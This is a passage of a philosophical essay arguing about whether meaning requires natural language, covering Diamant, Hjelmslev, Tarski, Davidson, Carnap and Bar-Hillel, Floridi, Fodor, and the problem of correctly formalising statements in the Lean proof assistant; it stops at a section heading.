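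Diamant thought that machines could have semantic information if people transferred it to them as ready-made stories, just as people teach it to each other. Diamant (2014), in *Cognitive Robotics*, states as a rule that semantics has to be taught and not learned. Diamant (2016), in *You want to survive the data deluge?*, adds that a system can adapt what it receives but cannot develop it alone. He admitted in 2013 that he did not know how to turn this into a working system, and in 2016 he still considered computers unsuited to processing text.

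He argues that raw data play no part in understanding, since people recognise a face equally well on a billboard and on a postage stamp, and read a word whatever its font. These examples show that people ignore absolute size and style. But the face has the same proportions in both images, and those proportions are easy to state mathematically. So the examples give no reason to think that recognition depends on language.

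His failure is also weaker evidence than he thinks. The algorithm looked at one image at a time, grouped pixels by similarity, and had no examples of what people call things. A stranger could not have worked out Revere's code by watching the steeple for a single night, but could have by watching both the steeple and the troops on many nights. Data that include what people do and say contain evidence of their conventions. A large collection of captioned photographs, for instance, records how people name what they see. If Diamant counts the captions as supplied from outside, then a program that learns from them meets his condition. If he counts them as data, he needs a reason why learning from them must fail, and the failure of an algorithm that had no captions is not such a reason. His 2015 paper opens with a list of recent successes that includes Google software for describing photographs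 in full sentences, but he kept to his view.

Diamant's rule also makes it hard to explain how any convention began, since someone must first have made the meanings that, on his account, everyone receives ready-made. In his essay on the brain, he allows for rare exceptions such as Newton and Einstein, but a community needs many conventions before someone like Newton can emerge.

### How "commonly" became "only"

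Diamant reasons that information is a description, that a description needs a language, and that semantic information describes groupings that people make by agreement. It doesn't follow that the language must be a natural one. In the 2012 paper he first writes that semantic information is "commonly" based on natural language, and a few pages later that only natural language can describe it. In between he argues that the groupings are conventional, but gives no reason why other languages could not describe them. The essay on the brain gives a practical reason for preferring natural language, namely that human beings, the only reasoning systems we know well, already use it. That may be a good reason for an engineer to choose it, but it doesn't rule out alternatives.

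An arbitrary convention can still be stated exactly in formal terms. For example, a two-column table can specify telegraph code completely. Conventions can also arise without words, as Skyrms's signalling creatures show. In Diamant's own case of images, if people see regions 3 and 7 as one object, the set $\{3, 7\}$ is enough to describe the grouping. Mathematics may not explain why people group the regions that way, but Diamant's claim was about which language can describe the grouping.

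He also makes exceptions that contradict the "only" in his thesis. In the same 2010 paper, just after saying that only natural language can represent semantic information, he adds that the most primitive organisms represent it in "proto-languages". By 2015 he had extended this to plants and bacteria. The essay on the brain describes bacterial colonies that store semantic information in loops of DNA outside the main chromosome, and that change their "dialect" by common agreement to protect themselves from members who live off the others' work. The shorter *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Diamant, 2015) defines intelligence as the ability to process information, especially semantic information, and credits bacteria and amoebas with intelligent behaviour. In 2012 he allowed that pictures and sounds have a "non-linguistic semantics". He also presented his work as a revival of Bar-Hillel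 and Carnap's theory, which dealt with sentences in a formal language.

The most charitable reading limits "only" to human beings and keeps the general claim that meaning depends on a code shared by a community. This reading is much more plausible, but Revere's lanterns and a bird's alarm call could both satisfy it, and neither is a natural language. It also leaves open whether an animal could have a meaningful state that it shares with no other animal. Diamant's definition rules out such a state, because if information is a description, then having it and stating it are the same thing.

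A defender could still make a better case than Diamant does. The set $\{3, 7\}$ records which regions belong together, but not that they are a lantern, and somebody would probably have to explain in English any symbol added for "lantern". The defender would then accept that mathematics can express semantic information, and claim only that its symbols depend on natural language for their meaning.

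## Natural language as the interpreter of all other symbols

The view that other symbols depend on natural language for their meaning is older than Diamant's work, and linguists, physicists and philosophers have argued for it. Some pointed out that people can put any formula into words but cannot put everything they say into formulas. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg based their argument on physics, where experimenters have to tell each other what they did. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs.

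### Translation into words

According to Caputo's *Omni-formativité ou omni-traductibilité des langues ?*, the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev held in his *Prolegomena to a Theory of Language* (1943) that every other conceivable system of signs can be translated into a natural language, because only natural languages can give form to any content. In 1947 he contrasted "restricted" languages, which suit particular purposes, with "unrestricted or pass-key" languages such as English and Danish. He wrote that any mathematical formula can be put into English, but not every English utterance can be put into a formula.

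Paul Revere's lanterns fit this description. Two lanterns translate into English as "the British have left by water", but nobody could have used the agreed code to ask whether Dr Church was a real Whig. Shannon's entropy formula also translates into English, as minus the sum, over all possible messages, of each message's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. This wording is clumsy, but a reader who knows the words could reconstruct the formula from it.

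The word "logarithm" came into English from mathematics. John Napier coined it for the tables he published in 1614. In *Truth and Proof*, the logician Alfred Tarski called everyday language universal and said it continually expands to express whatever any other language can. So English can translate mathematics partly because English speakers have taken words from mathematicians, which is a poor reason to think that mathematics got its meaning from English.

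The American semiotician Thomas Sebeok called Hjelmslev's position an "unfounded dogma" that ranks every other kind of sign below words. "Unfounded" seems fair, because Hjelmslev declined to ask where this property of languages came from and supposed that scholars would understand it better once they knew more about other sign systems. Music is a harder case than codes and formulas. An English speaker can name the notes of a melody in order, but it is much less clear that anyone can put into words what the melody expresses, if it expresses anything.

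Even if Hjelmslev's claim had no exceptions, it would not support Diamant's. A translation can be right or wrong only if the original already means something. Anyone who translated the two lanterns of 18 April as "the British have left by land" would have been wrong, because the lanterns stood for water. The argument from translation therefore answers the *stating* question, since people can state more in English than in a code or a restricted notation, but it gives no reason to think that codes and notations lack content of their own. Hjelmslev also concluded that ontology, the study of what exists, must rest on linguistics, which *Semiotic Crumbs* (2023) criticises. For that conclusion he needed the further premise that things have no form we can study until a language gives them one.

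Émile Benveniste, a French linguist, claimed something closer to what a defender of Diamant needs. In a 1969 essay he called language the "interpreting system" of all other sign systems, and held that only language also allows its users to comment on its own meanings. As Gramigna (2013) explains in *The place of language among sign systems*, his reason was that language has two kinds of meaning. People recognise its individual signs, as a French speaker recognises a French word, and they also understand what someone says by combining those signs on a particular occasion. Benveniste thought that polite gestures have only recognisable signs, while works of art have meaning only as a whole.

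This separates English from etiquette and painting, but less clearly from mathematics. Mathematicians recognise the signs of their notation and also understand formulas that nobody has written before, much as anyone who knows binary can read a new numeral. Benveniste could reply that the meaning of what people say depends on who is speaking and when, whereas the meaning of a formula does not. The difference is real, but he would still have to explain why interpreting other symbols depends on it. He was also unsure how to classify language. *La langue est-elle encore un système sémiotique ?* (Dessons, 2020) quotes him asking in his last lectures whether it is a sign system in the same sense as the others, or something else.

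Juri Lotman and Boris Uspensky, of a Soviet school of semiotics, agreed with Benveniste that only natural languages can be used to talk about other sign systems, but they doubted that those systems get their meaning from natural language. Gramigna thinks they misdescribed Benveniste, who had not discussed "cultural models" in their sense, but the distinction between describing a sign system and giving it meaning matters whether or not it applies to him. Lotman and Uspensky also thought that languages cannot be separated from the cultures in which people use them, while Benveniste, according to *Émile Benveniste and the Rhuthmoi*, held that only language makes society possible.

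The critic Roland Barthes (1964) claimed that other signs depend on words. He wrote that objects, images and patterns of behaviour signify on a large scale, "but never autonomously". He set aside codes such as the Highway Code as being of slight interest. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to understand modern society, but it doesn't weaken such codes as counterexamples to the claim that meaning needs natural language.

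### Explaining a sign and giving it a meaning

Benveniste wrote that anyone who studies a non-linguistic sign system has to use language as an intermediary. He was right, but this does not show that other signs get their meaning from words. Geologists also have to use language to study rocks, and rocks do not depend on language. To support the stronger view, one would have to show that the signs themselves depend on language, not only the study of them.

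One of Hjelmslev's examples shows that people can explain a sign in English without giving it its meaning. The Welsh word *glas* covers blue, part of what English speakers call green and part of what they call grey. English has no single word with this range, but that description explains *glas* fairly well. Welsh speakers understood the word before anyone explained it in English. Welsh is also a natural language, however, so the example does not prove that other kinds of sign can have meaning by themselves.

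An explanation can create a meaning or report one. When Revere told Colonel Conant that two lanterns would mean water, his words gave the lanterns their meaning. A historian who explains the code today uses almost the same words but only reports what Revere and Conant agreed, and a mistake by the historian would not change what the lanterns meant. A biologist who explains a bird's alarm call as "danger here now" is also reporting. The birds called and reacted to each other before any biologist listened, so if the call has a meaning, it did not come from the biologist's explanation.

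So the fact that speakers can explain any sign system in words does not show that the system had no meaning before the explanation. The *fixing* question depends on how each system got started. Mathematical notation supports the defender of natural language, because mathematicians usually introduce a new symbol in words, as Shannon did with $H$, but animal signals had no such introduction.

### The liar paradox

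People also use English to talk about English, and Tarski found that this ability can lead to contradictions. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) pointed out that speakers of an everyday language can name any of its sentences, for instance by putting it in quotation marks, and can call those sentences true. He called a language "semantically closed" if its users can do both in the language itself and can assert all the sentences that settle how to use "true".

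He started from a requirement that looks harmless:

> "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

On the left is the name of a sentence, and on the right the sentence itself. Tarski required the same pattern to hold for every sentence $p$ of the language:

> "$p$" is true if and only if $p$.

In his 1969 article, which appeared in *Scientific American*, there was a single sentence in red on page 65. Shortened a little, it read: *The red sentence on page 65 is false.* If we call this sentence $s$, a contradiction follows in three steps:

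1. Anyone who looks at the page can see that $s$ is the red sentence on page 65.
2. By Tarski's pattern, $s$ is true if and only if the red sentence on page 65 is false.
3. By step 1, "the red sentence on page 65" is just another name for $s$, so we can put $s$ in its place in step 2. Therefore $s$ is true if and only if $s$ is false.

Tarski used "false" to mean "not true". So if $s$ is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true.

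Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not solve the problem. Tarski imagined a book of 100 pages with one sentence on each. Each of the first 99 pages has the sentence "The sentence on the next page is true," and page 100 has "The sentence on page 1 is false." No sentence refers to itself, but together they lead to a contradiction. If the first sentence is true, then so are all the others, but if the hundredth is true, the first is false. If the first sentence is false, then so are all the others, but if the hundredth is false, the first is true.

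Another way out would be to stop describing sentences as true, and to treat "it is true that all cats are black" as a long way of saying that all cats are black. Tarski objected that people could then no longer say some things worth saying. For example, a historian who finds that all the known theorems of an ancient mathematician are true might guess that any theorems found later will also be true. Without "true" as a description of sentences, the historian could not state this guess, since nobody yet knows what those theorems are.

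Tarski traced the contradiction to two assumptions: that the language is semantically closed and that the ordinary laws of logic hold in it. He kept the logic and gave up closed languages. To define truth for one language, the object language, he used another, the metalanguage, which has to be richer than the first. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still richer language. He thought the question of whether English is inconsistent had no exact meaning, because nobody has specified exactly which expressions are English sentences or which of them speakers may assert. He only guessed that an exactly specified language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent.

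These results support Hjelmslev's view in one respect. English speakers can discuss in English whether any English sentence is true, but users of a consistent formal language with ordinary logic can't do the same in that language under Tarski's pattern. However, Tarski thought that science does not need this ability. For example, chemists need names for elements and molecules, but not for their own sentences.

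Tarski's method also counts against the claim that only a natural language can interpret other symbols. He required the metalanguage to be richer than the object language but not to be natural, and he assumed it would have the same kind of formal structure as known formalized languages. One formal language can therefore interpret another.

A defender of natural language will ask what interprets the metalanguage. Tarski's method supplies another language, and then another, and in practice people stop when they reach one they already understand. Tarski remarked that the only formalized languages of real interest are fragments of natural languages or at least translatable into them. The defender can end the regress at English by saying that use gives English words their meaning. But mathematicians also use their notation every day, often without putting it into words, so the defender needs to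 explain why use can't give mathematical symbols meaning too.

### Reporting an experiment

Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, drew on the history of his field in *Physics and Philosophy* to argue that understanding must ultimately rest on natural language, because only there can we be "certain to touch reality".

Heisenberg thought that scientists make their concepts precise by connecting them in a mathematical scheme, but that this doesn't establish how far the scheme applies. Newton's precise concepts of space and time had to change when Einstein developed the theory of relativity, and the nineteenth century's concept of matter had to change when physicists investigated the atom. Heisenberg thought that the vaguer everyday concepts had survived unchanged. Physicists still talked about matter and facts in the ordinary way when they described their atomic experiments.

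His uncertainty relation shows how a precise concept can reach its limits. Katsumori, in *Heisenberg on Science, Language, and the Question of Objectivity*, describes the thought experiment that Heisenberg used to explain it. An observer finds an electron's position by shining light on it. Light of a shorter wavelength gives a more exact position, but it also disturbs the electron's momentum more. Roughly,

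$$\Delta x \cdot \Delta p \sim h,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ are the uncertainties in position and momentum and $h$ is Planck's constant, about $6.6\times10^{-34}$ joule seconds. If the observer locates an electron to within $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by about 7 million metres a second. For a one-kilogram lantern that someone has located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the uncertainty in velocity is less than $10^{-27}$ metres a second. People can therefore speak of the lantern's position and momentum together as if both were exact, but they can't do this for the electron.

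Bohr, Heisenberg's mentor, wrote in a 1949 essay on his debates with Einstein that physicists must describe all the evidence in classical terms, however far the phenomena go beyond classical physics. He explained that the word "experiment" refers to a situation where we can tell others what we have done and what we have learned. A report therefore has to describe things such as the lamp, the shutter and the spot on the photographic plate unambiguously, in ordinary language with the help of classical physics.

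The physicist John Bell later objected to this division of the world into quantum objects and classical apparatus, because nobody had said exactly where the boundary lies and the apparatus also consists of atoms. A follower of Bohr can reply that the division is about how we describe things, not what they are made of, and that physicists still have to agree on what they did with the apparatus. This seems right, but their reports combine ordinary language with terms such as "momentum", which physicists define with equations. Bohr's requirement therefore makes some mathematics part of the language in which people report evidence.

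Heisenberg's argument has a different weakness. Vague concepts survive new discoveries because they commit their users to so little, so their survival is not good evidence that they touch reality. Where everyday thinking is definite, physics has sometimes contradicted it. For example, most people assume that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but according to relativity, the answer can depend on how the observer is moving. Katsumori reports that Heisenberg also thought putting something into language gives form to reality as well as grasping it. If so, speakers who feel certain that they are touching reality may be touching something their own words have shaped.

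These arguments from physics mostly concern the *fixing* question, because they are about how physicists connect their symbols with what happens in a laboratory. Neither Heisenberg nor Bohr showed that a creature must speak to be in touch with its surroundings. Heisenberg suggested the contrary in a manuscript from 1941–42, where he wrote that migratory birds find their way south precisely because they cannot think or speak about the way.

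### Davidson on belief

Davidson's argument concerns the *having* question, and its conclusion is the most radical of those discussed here. Someone has a propositional attitude when they believe, hope or fear that something is so. Davidson argued that only creatures with a language can have such attitudes. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument from two of his papers, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982):

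1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If a creature has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If a creature has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. Therefore, if a creature has propositional attitudes, it has language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Few people would dispute that a creature with hopes and fears also has beliefs. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, because someone who holds a belief has to grasp that it could be false. He thought that this concept requires language because a creature learns to distinguish how things are from how it takes them to be by communicating with someone else about the same object, a process he called triangulation.

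Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that on each plausible reading one of the premises is false or lacks support. In the most demanding sense, having the concept requires being able to pass a false-belief test. In a typical version, a child watches a character put a toy away and leave, sees someone move the toy, and then has to say where the character will look for it. On the usual account, children first pass at around the age of four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell people what they think and want, so they have beliefs without having this concept, and premise 2 is false. Some psychologists using tests without words report that fifteen-month-olds already understand false beliefs. If they are right, premise 3 is false instead, because infants of that age have very little language.

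In the least demanding sense, a creature has the concept if it can register that the world differs from what it expected. Davidson offered surprise as the sign of this. Roskies cites an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, in which five-month-old infants saw someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. The infants looked longer when the screen came down to show one toy than when it showed two. Other sums with up to three toys gave similar results. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes they did not expect, so it would not help Davidson to say that infants have an undeveloped capacity for language.

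In an intermediate sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it can credit others with representing the world. Roskies considers the evidence here less settled. In one study, subordinate chimpanzees approached food only when a dominant one could not see it, which suggests that they took account of what the dominant chimpanzee could see. Whether animals can credit others with beliefs is still an open question. Roskies also mentions unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey that casts doubt on how researchers have interpreted some of the evidence for such attitudes. Roskies thinks Davidson's argument seems convincing because readers take the concept of belief in a weak sense in premise 2 and a strong one in premise 3. If the sense changes, the conclusion does not follow.

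Hans-Johann Glock, who examined Davidson's arguments in 2000, also found this one unconvincing, but he accepted more of Davidson's view. He agreed that much thought depends on language, and he credited animals only with simple thoughts.

Davidson has a good reply to the evidence from infants' looking times. An infant who looks longer has detected a mismatch, and simple mechanisms can do that. Davidson noted that even a snail behaves differently in different circumstances. He compared toilet-training a child or a dog with fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither teaches anyone a concept. On his view, a believer must be able to see its earlier belief as a mistake, and looking longer does not show that ability. Roskies suggests that an infant could compare an image of the expected toys with the scene and give priority to the scene. But a simple machine could do the same, and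 few people would say that it had the concept of belief.

This reply protects premise 3 only by making the concept of belief more demanding, which makes premise 2 less plausible. A creature could surely be wrong without any idea of being wrong, just as it can be ill without any idea of illness. Davidson did not claim to have proved premise 3. In 1982 he admitted that he did not know how to show that the contrast between belief and truth can come only from communication, although he could not think of another source.

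Davidson also argued from the content of beliefs, using an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs up a tree that happens to be a maple. Davidson thought that without speech, we have no grounds for saying the dog believes the cat went up the tree rather than up the maple, so the dog has no definite belief. Roskies doubts that even all human beliefs have such definite content. She adds that if thought did need something like a language, it could be an inner one that the animal never speaks.

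Some of Davidson's remarks suggest a more modest view, that language is the only adequate evidence of what a creature thinks. In "Rational Animals" he said that such considerations point towards language but do not demonstrate that thought requires it. The modest view is easier to accept, but it does not imply that animals have no beliefs. Human behaviour can be hard to interpret too. Davidson describes a person pulling on both ends of a string. She might want to pull it in two directions, or to find out which of her hands is stronger, but in fact she wants to break it. Our uncertainty ends when she tells us so, but she wanted to break the string before she told us. A follower of Davidson can answer that she could have told us at any time, whereas a dog never can. But concluding from this that the dog has no such wants assumes that wanting something depends on being able to say so.

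## Meaning in formal languages

Formal languages have exact sentences, but nobody grows up speaking them, so it is not obvious how they come to mean anything. One answer, which grew out of Tarski's work on truth, is that a formula has meaning once someone has settled what would make it true.

### Truth under an interpretation

An interpretation, which connects symbols with things and properties, also needs a domain: the collection of things the language is about. Suppose the domain contains the British column, Revere and Newman, and their names are $b$, $r$ and $n$. Let $W$ stand for the set of those who left Boston by water on 18 April 1775. The column and Revere belong to this set, and Newman does not. Four rules then settle the truth of every sentence in a small language:

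1. $W(b)$ is true if the thing that $b$ names belongs to the set that $W$ stands for.
2. $\neg A$ ("not $A$") is true if $A$ is not true.
3. $A \wedge B$ ("$A$ and $B$") is true if both are true.
4. $\forall x\,A(x)$ ("for every $x$, $A(x)$") is true if $A$ holds for each thing in the domain.

So $\forall x\,W(x)$ is false, because Newman stayed behind, and $\neg\forall x\,W(x)$ is true. The four rules also apply to sentences built with them, so they cover sentences of any length. Someone can know a sentence's truth conditions without knowing whether it is true. Before Colonel Conant looked up at the steeple, he could not have known whether $W(b)$ was true, but he could have known what would make it true. Many philosophers think that knowing a statement's truth conditions is most of what it takes to understand it. If they are right, $W(b)$, unlike a mere correlation, is about the column and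 could be false.

A single set is not enough to give the meaning of a predicate. In this domain, the column and Revere both left by water and reached Lexington, and Newman did neither, so "left by water" and "reached Lexington" have the same set although they mean different things. Logicians therefore assign a predicate a set for every possible situation. In a situation where the column marched by land and still reached Lexington, the two sets differ.

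Richard Montague, an American logician, applied this machinery to English. In "Universal Grammar" (1970) he wrote that he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He supported the claim by writing grammars for fragments of English in which every rule for combining words had a matching rule for combining their meanings. One of his best-known devices deals with phrases like "every soldier". "Every soldier marched" and "Revere marched" have the same form in English, but predicate logic splits up the phrase and translates the first sentence as "for every $x$, if $x$ is a soldier, $x$ marched". Montague let "every soldier" stand for the set of all properties that every soldier has, and "Revere" for the set of all properties that Revere has. Each sentence is true if marching belongs to the relevant set, so one rule covers both.

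Montague's fragments were small and left out much of what people do with English, such as using vague words or hinting at things. Tarski's worry about a language that can describe its own truth also concerns English as a whole, not a fragment. The fragments are still good evidence that sentence meanings can be built up in the same way in English and in logic. They are not evidence about where the parts get their meanings, because Montague's rules show how the meaning of "every soldier marched" depends on the meanings of "soldier" and "marched" but take those two meanings as given. A defender of natural language could fairly object that Tarski's method assigns $W$ a set without explaining the connection, but the same objection applies equally to Montague's treatment of English.

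### How much a sentence rules out

Truth conditions also allow a measure of information that takes account of meaning. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, started from the idea that a sentence is informative to the extent that it rules things out. Take a language with names for two objects, $a$ and $b$, and one predicate, "wet". There are four possible states:

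1. Both are wet.
2. Only $a$ is wet.
3. Only $b$ is wet.
4. Neither is wet.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel identified the content of a sentence with the states it excludes. If $p(s)$ is the probability that sentence $s$ is true, before anyone has any evidence, they had two ways of measuring its content:

$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = \log_2\frac{1}{1-\text{cont}(s)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p(s)}.$$

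With all four states equally likely, the results are:

| Sentence | States excluded | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ is wet or not wet | none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ is wet or $b$ is wet | 4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| $a$ is wet | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both are wet | 2, 3, 4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| $a$ is wet and not wet | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | infinite |

They needed two measures because each adds up in different cases. "$a$ is wet" and "$b$ is wet" carry 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so inf adds up. Each has a cont of 1/2, but "both are wet" has a cont of only 3/4, because the two original sentences both exclude state 4 and the sum counts it twice. If two sentences exclude no state in common, cont adds up and inf doesn't. For example, "$a$ is wet or $b$ is wet" excludes only state 4, and "$a$ is wet or $b$ is dry" excludes only state 3. Each has a cont of 1/4, and together they amount to "$a$ is wet", which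 has a cont of 1/2.

The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but the theory also describes a statement's content, which Shannon left out. "$a$ is wet" and "$b$ is wet" both carry 1 bit, but their contents differ because they exclude different states. Changing the probabilities can change how many bits a statement carries without changing its content. Carnap devised another way of assigning probabilities, which allows people to learn from experience. It gives 1/3 each to "both wet" and "neither wet" and 1/6 each to the other two states, so finding $a$ wet makes it likelier that $b$ is wet too. "Both are wet" then carries about 1.58 bits instead of 2, but it still excludes the same three states.

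Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that the language can express, clumsily, how many things have a property, but not a length or a mass. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later extended the theory to full predicate logic. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's metalanguage, in which they explained their symbols, matters more for the dispute about natural language. It was a part of ordinary English with a few additions. But every figure in the table would be the same if $W$ meant "red" instead of "wet". So the theory can measure the content of formal sentences, but only after someone has said what the predicates mean.

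The last row of the table, where a contradiction gets the maximum score, has troubled philosophers more. Carnap and Bar-Hillel held that one sentence contains all the information in another exactly when the first implies the second. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, because there is no state in which the contradiction is true and the other sentence is false, so it must contain all the information there is. They accepted this result, saying that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

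The top row also has the odd consequence that $17 \times 19 = 323$ carries no semantic information, since mathematical truths exclude nothing. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that a particular person might learn a great deal from it, but said that their measure suits an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. They compared this receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which does not exist but is useful in calculations. The simplification is reasonable for sentences about wet objects, but it means that the theory can't be used to explain what a mathematician learns from a theorem.

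### Must information be true?

Floridi's requirement that information be true is his answer to the paradox about contradictions. On his theory, the informativeness of a sentence depends on its distance $\Theta$ from the situation it describes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as

$$\iota = 1 - \Theta^2.$$

An exact and complete description has $\Theta = 0$ and scores 1. A tautology such as "$a$ is wet or not wet" has $\Theta = 1$ and a contradiction has $\Theta = -1$, so both score 0. A true sentence with $\Theta = 0.5$, halfway to a tautology, scores 0.75. False sentences can also score above zero. Floridi holds that they can be informative but are not information.

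Floridi's *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003) argues that only the true parts and true consequences of a partly false report are information. In his example, two guests are coming to dinner and one is a vegetarian, but someone tells the cook that three are coming and one is a vegetarian. The whole report might seem to count as information because it includes a truth, implies another (more than one guest is coming) and helps the cook make enough food. Floridi replied that the help is accidental, since the same kind of mistake could have left the cook with food for three when a hundred guests were coming.

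The truth condition removes the paradox but also excludes much that was never paradoxical. Floridi requires semantic information to be *contingently* true, meaning that it is true but could have been false. Requiring only that it could have been true and could have been false would be enough to exclude contradictions and tautologies, and would admit the cook's report. Other philosophers avoid the paradox by measuring how close a sentence comes to the whole truth, which even a false sentence can do to some degree. Floridi's condition therefore needs a separate defence, and ordinary usage doesn't supply one because it supports both sides. In any case, a formula can have content whether it is true or false.

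Floridi set aside the question of how symbols get their content, which he called one of the hardest problems in semantics.

### A language for thinking in

If the American philosopher Jerry Fodor was right, every child uses something like a formal language before learning a natural one. His language of thought hypothesis, which he developed in a 1975 book, holds that thinking consists of operations on inner sentences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these sentences resemble a computer's machine language or the formulas of logic, not a natural language such as Spanish or Haitian Creole.

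Fodor argued for this partly from the way children learn their first language. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn the word "wet", a child has to work out which things it applies to.
2. The only account anyone has of such learning is that the child forms a hypothesis and tests it. An example would be: "wet" applies to a thing if and only if the thing has liquid on it.
3. To form the hypothesis, the child must already be able to represent having liquid on it.
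4. So the child already has a system of representation that can express whatever the new word expresses.
5. That system can't be another language that the child has learned, or the same argument would apply to it. It must be innate.

If the argument works, it reverses Diamant's thesis, because English words would get their meaning by being matched with inner symbols that nobody ever explained in English. But it also has the hard-to-accept implications that children are born with the means to represent carburettors and parliaments, and that learning a language can never enable anyone to have thoughts they couldn't have had before.

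Critics usually attack step 2. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses about them. She thinks that small children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, and later notice that each word stands for one more object than the word before it. They use words they only partly understand to build a concept of number that they lacked. If this is right, language helps to create some meanings, and Fodor's conclusion is too strong. But it would not follow that children start with no meanings, because on Carey's account they must be able to tell one object from two before the list can help them.

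Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave another argument in 1988, which doesn't depend on how children learn. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same holds for almost any relation. They argued that this would be a strange coincidence unless thoughts, like sentences, had parts that can be rearranged. Much of the evidence comes from people's speech and from introspection, so it is weaker for infants and animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to fill this gap by arguing that a creature that can learn that one thing stands in some relation to another can also learn the reverse.

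The main rival view is that people think with images, maps or models. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason by building and inspecting a small mental model of the situation. Suppose someone hears that the lantern is to the left of the bell and the bell is to the left of the rope. They imagine the three in a row and see that the lantern is to the left of the rope. A reasoner with only sentences would need the extra rule that if one thing is to the left of a second, and the second is to the left of a third, then the first is to the left of the third. Models can also partly explain the observation about Louise and Abdel, since anyone who can imagine the lantern to the left of the bell can imagine them the other way round.

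Images cannot easily express "not" and "or". A picture of a park without rabbits also lacks horses and lanterns, and nothing in it singles out the rabbits. Johnson-Laird handled "or" by proposing that people keep several models in mind, and "not" partly by adding a symbol to the model. The added symbol is a partial concession to Fodor's view that thought uses language-like symbols.

Psychologists have used hidden rewards to test for the concepts "or" and "not". Shilpa Mody and Carey (2016) hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups and showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the untouched pair has only an even chance. A child who merely avoids the empty cup would pick the certain one about a third of the time. Children aged three to five favoured the certain cup, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. This is decent evidence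 that the older children reasoned by exclusion, but it doesn't show that they used inner sentences. A child could also imagine the sticker in each cup of the pair and discard the image that turned out to be wrong. Many defenders of the language of thought, including Fodor, accept that people use images and maps as well.

Sentences in a language of thought would also need an interpretation. Nobody tells a child what the symbols in its head stand for, and if the child had to read them, it would need another inner language to do so. Fodor answered that these symbols get their content from causal connections with things in the world. The language of thought's structure, which he argued for in 1975, doesn't supply that content by itself.

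### What a proof checker can't check

Mathematicians now face a practical version of the same problem. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The statement takes up one line, which in ordinary notation is:

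$$\text{If } \zeta(s)=0,\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \text{and}\ s\neq 1,\ \text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and the statement separately. Several independent programs had checked the proof. For the statement, the communities relied on experts in number theory and in Lean, who had read it carefully. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the statement was already in it.)

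The condition $s \neq 1$ shows what those experts had to look for. In ordinary mathematics $\zeta$ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Lean's $\zeta$ has an arbitrary one there, about $-0.977$. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal statement without this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value is not 0, the condition is unnecessary but harmless. The condition excluding negative even numbers is essential, since $\zeta(-2) = 0$ and the real part of $-2$ is not ½.

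Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, gives a simpler example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The Lean version is therefore false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

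Mistakes that leave a statement true are harder to catch than mistakes that make it false, because nobody can prove a false statement. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, for the same reason that Carnap and Bar-Hillel had to give contradictions the maximum content. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found this error in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of formal problems that researchers use to test AI systems. They ran automatic checks on five such collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could prove that the statement was faulty. Many of the problems are copies of one another, so the counts don't give an error rate.

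### How often formal statements miss their meaning

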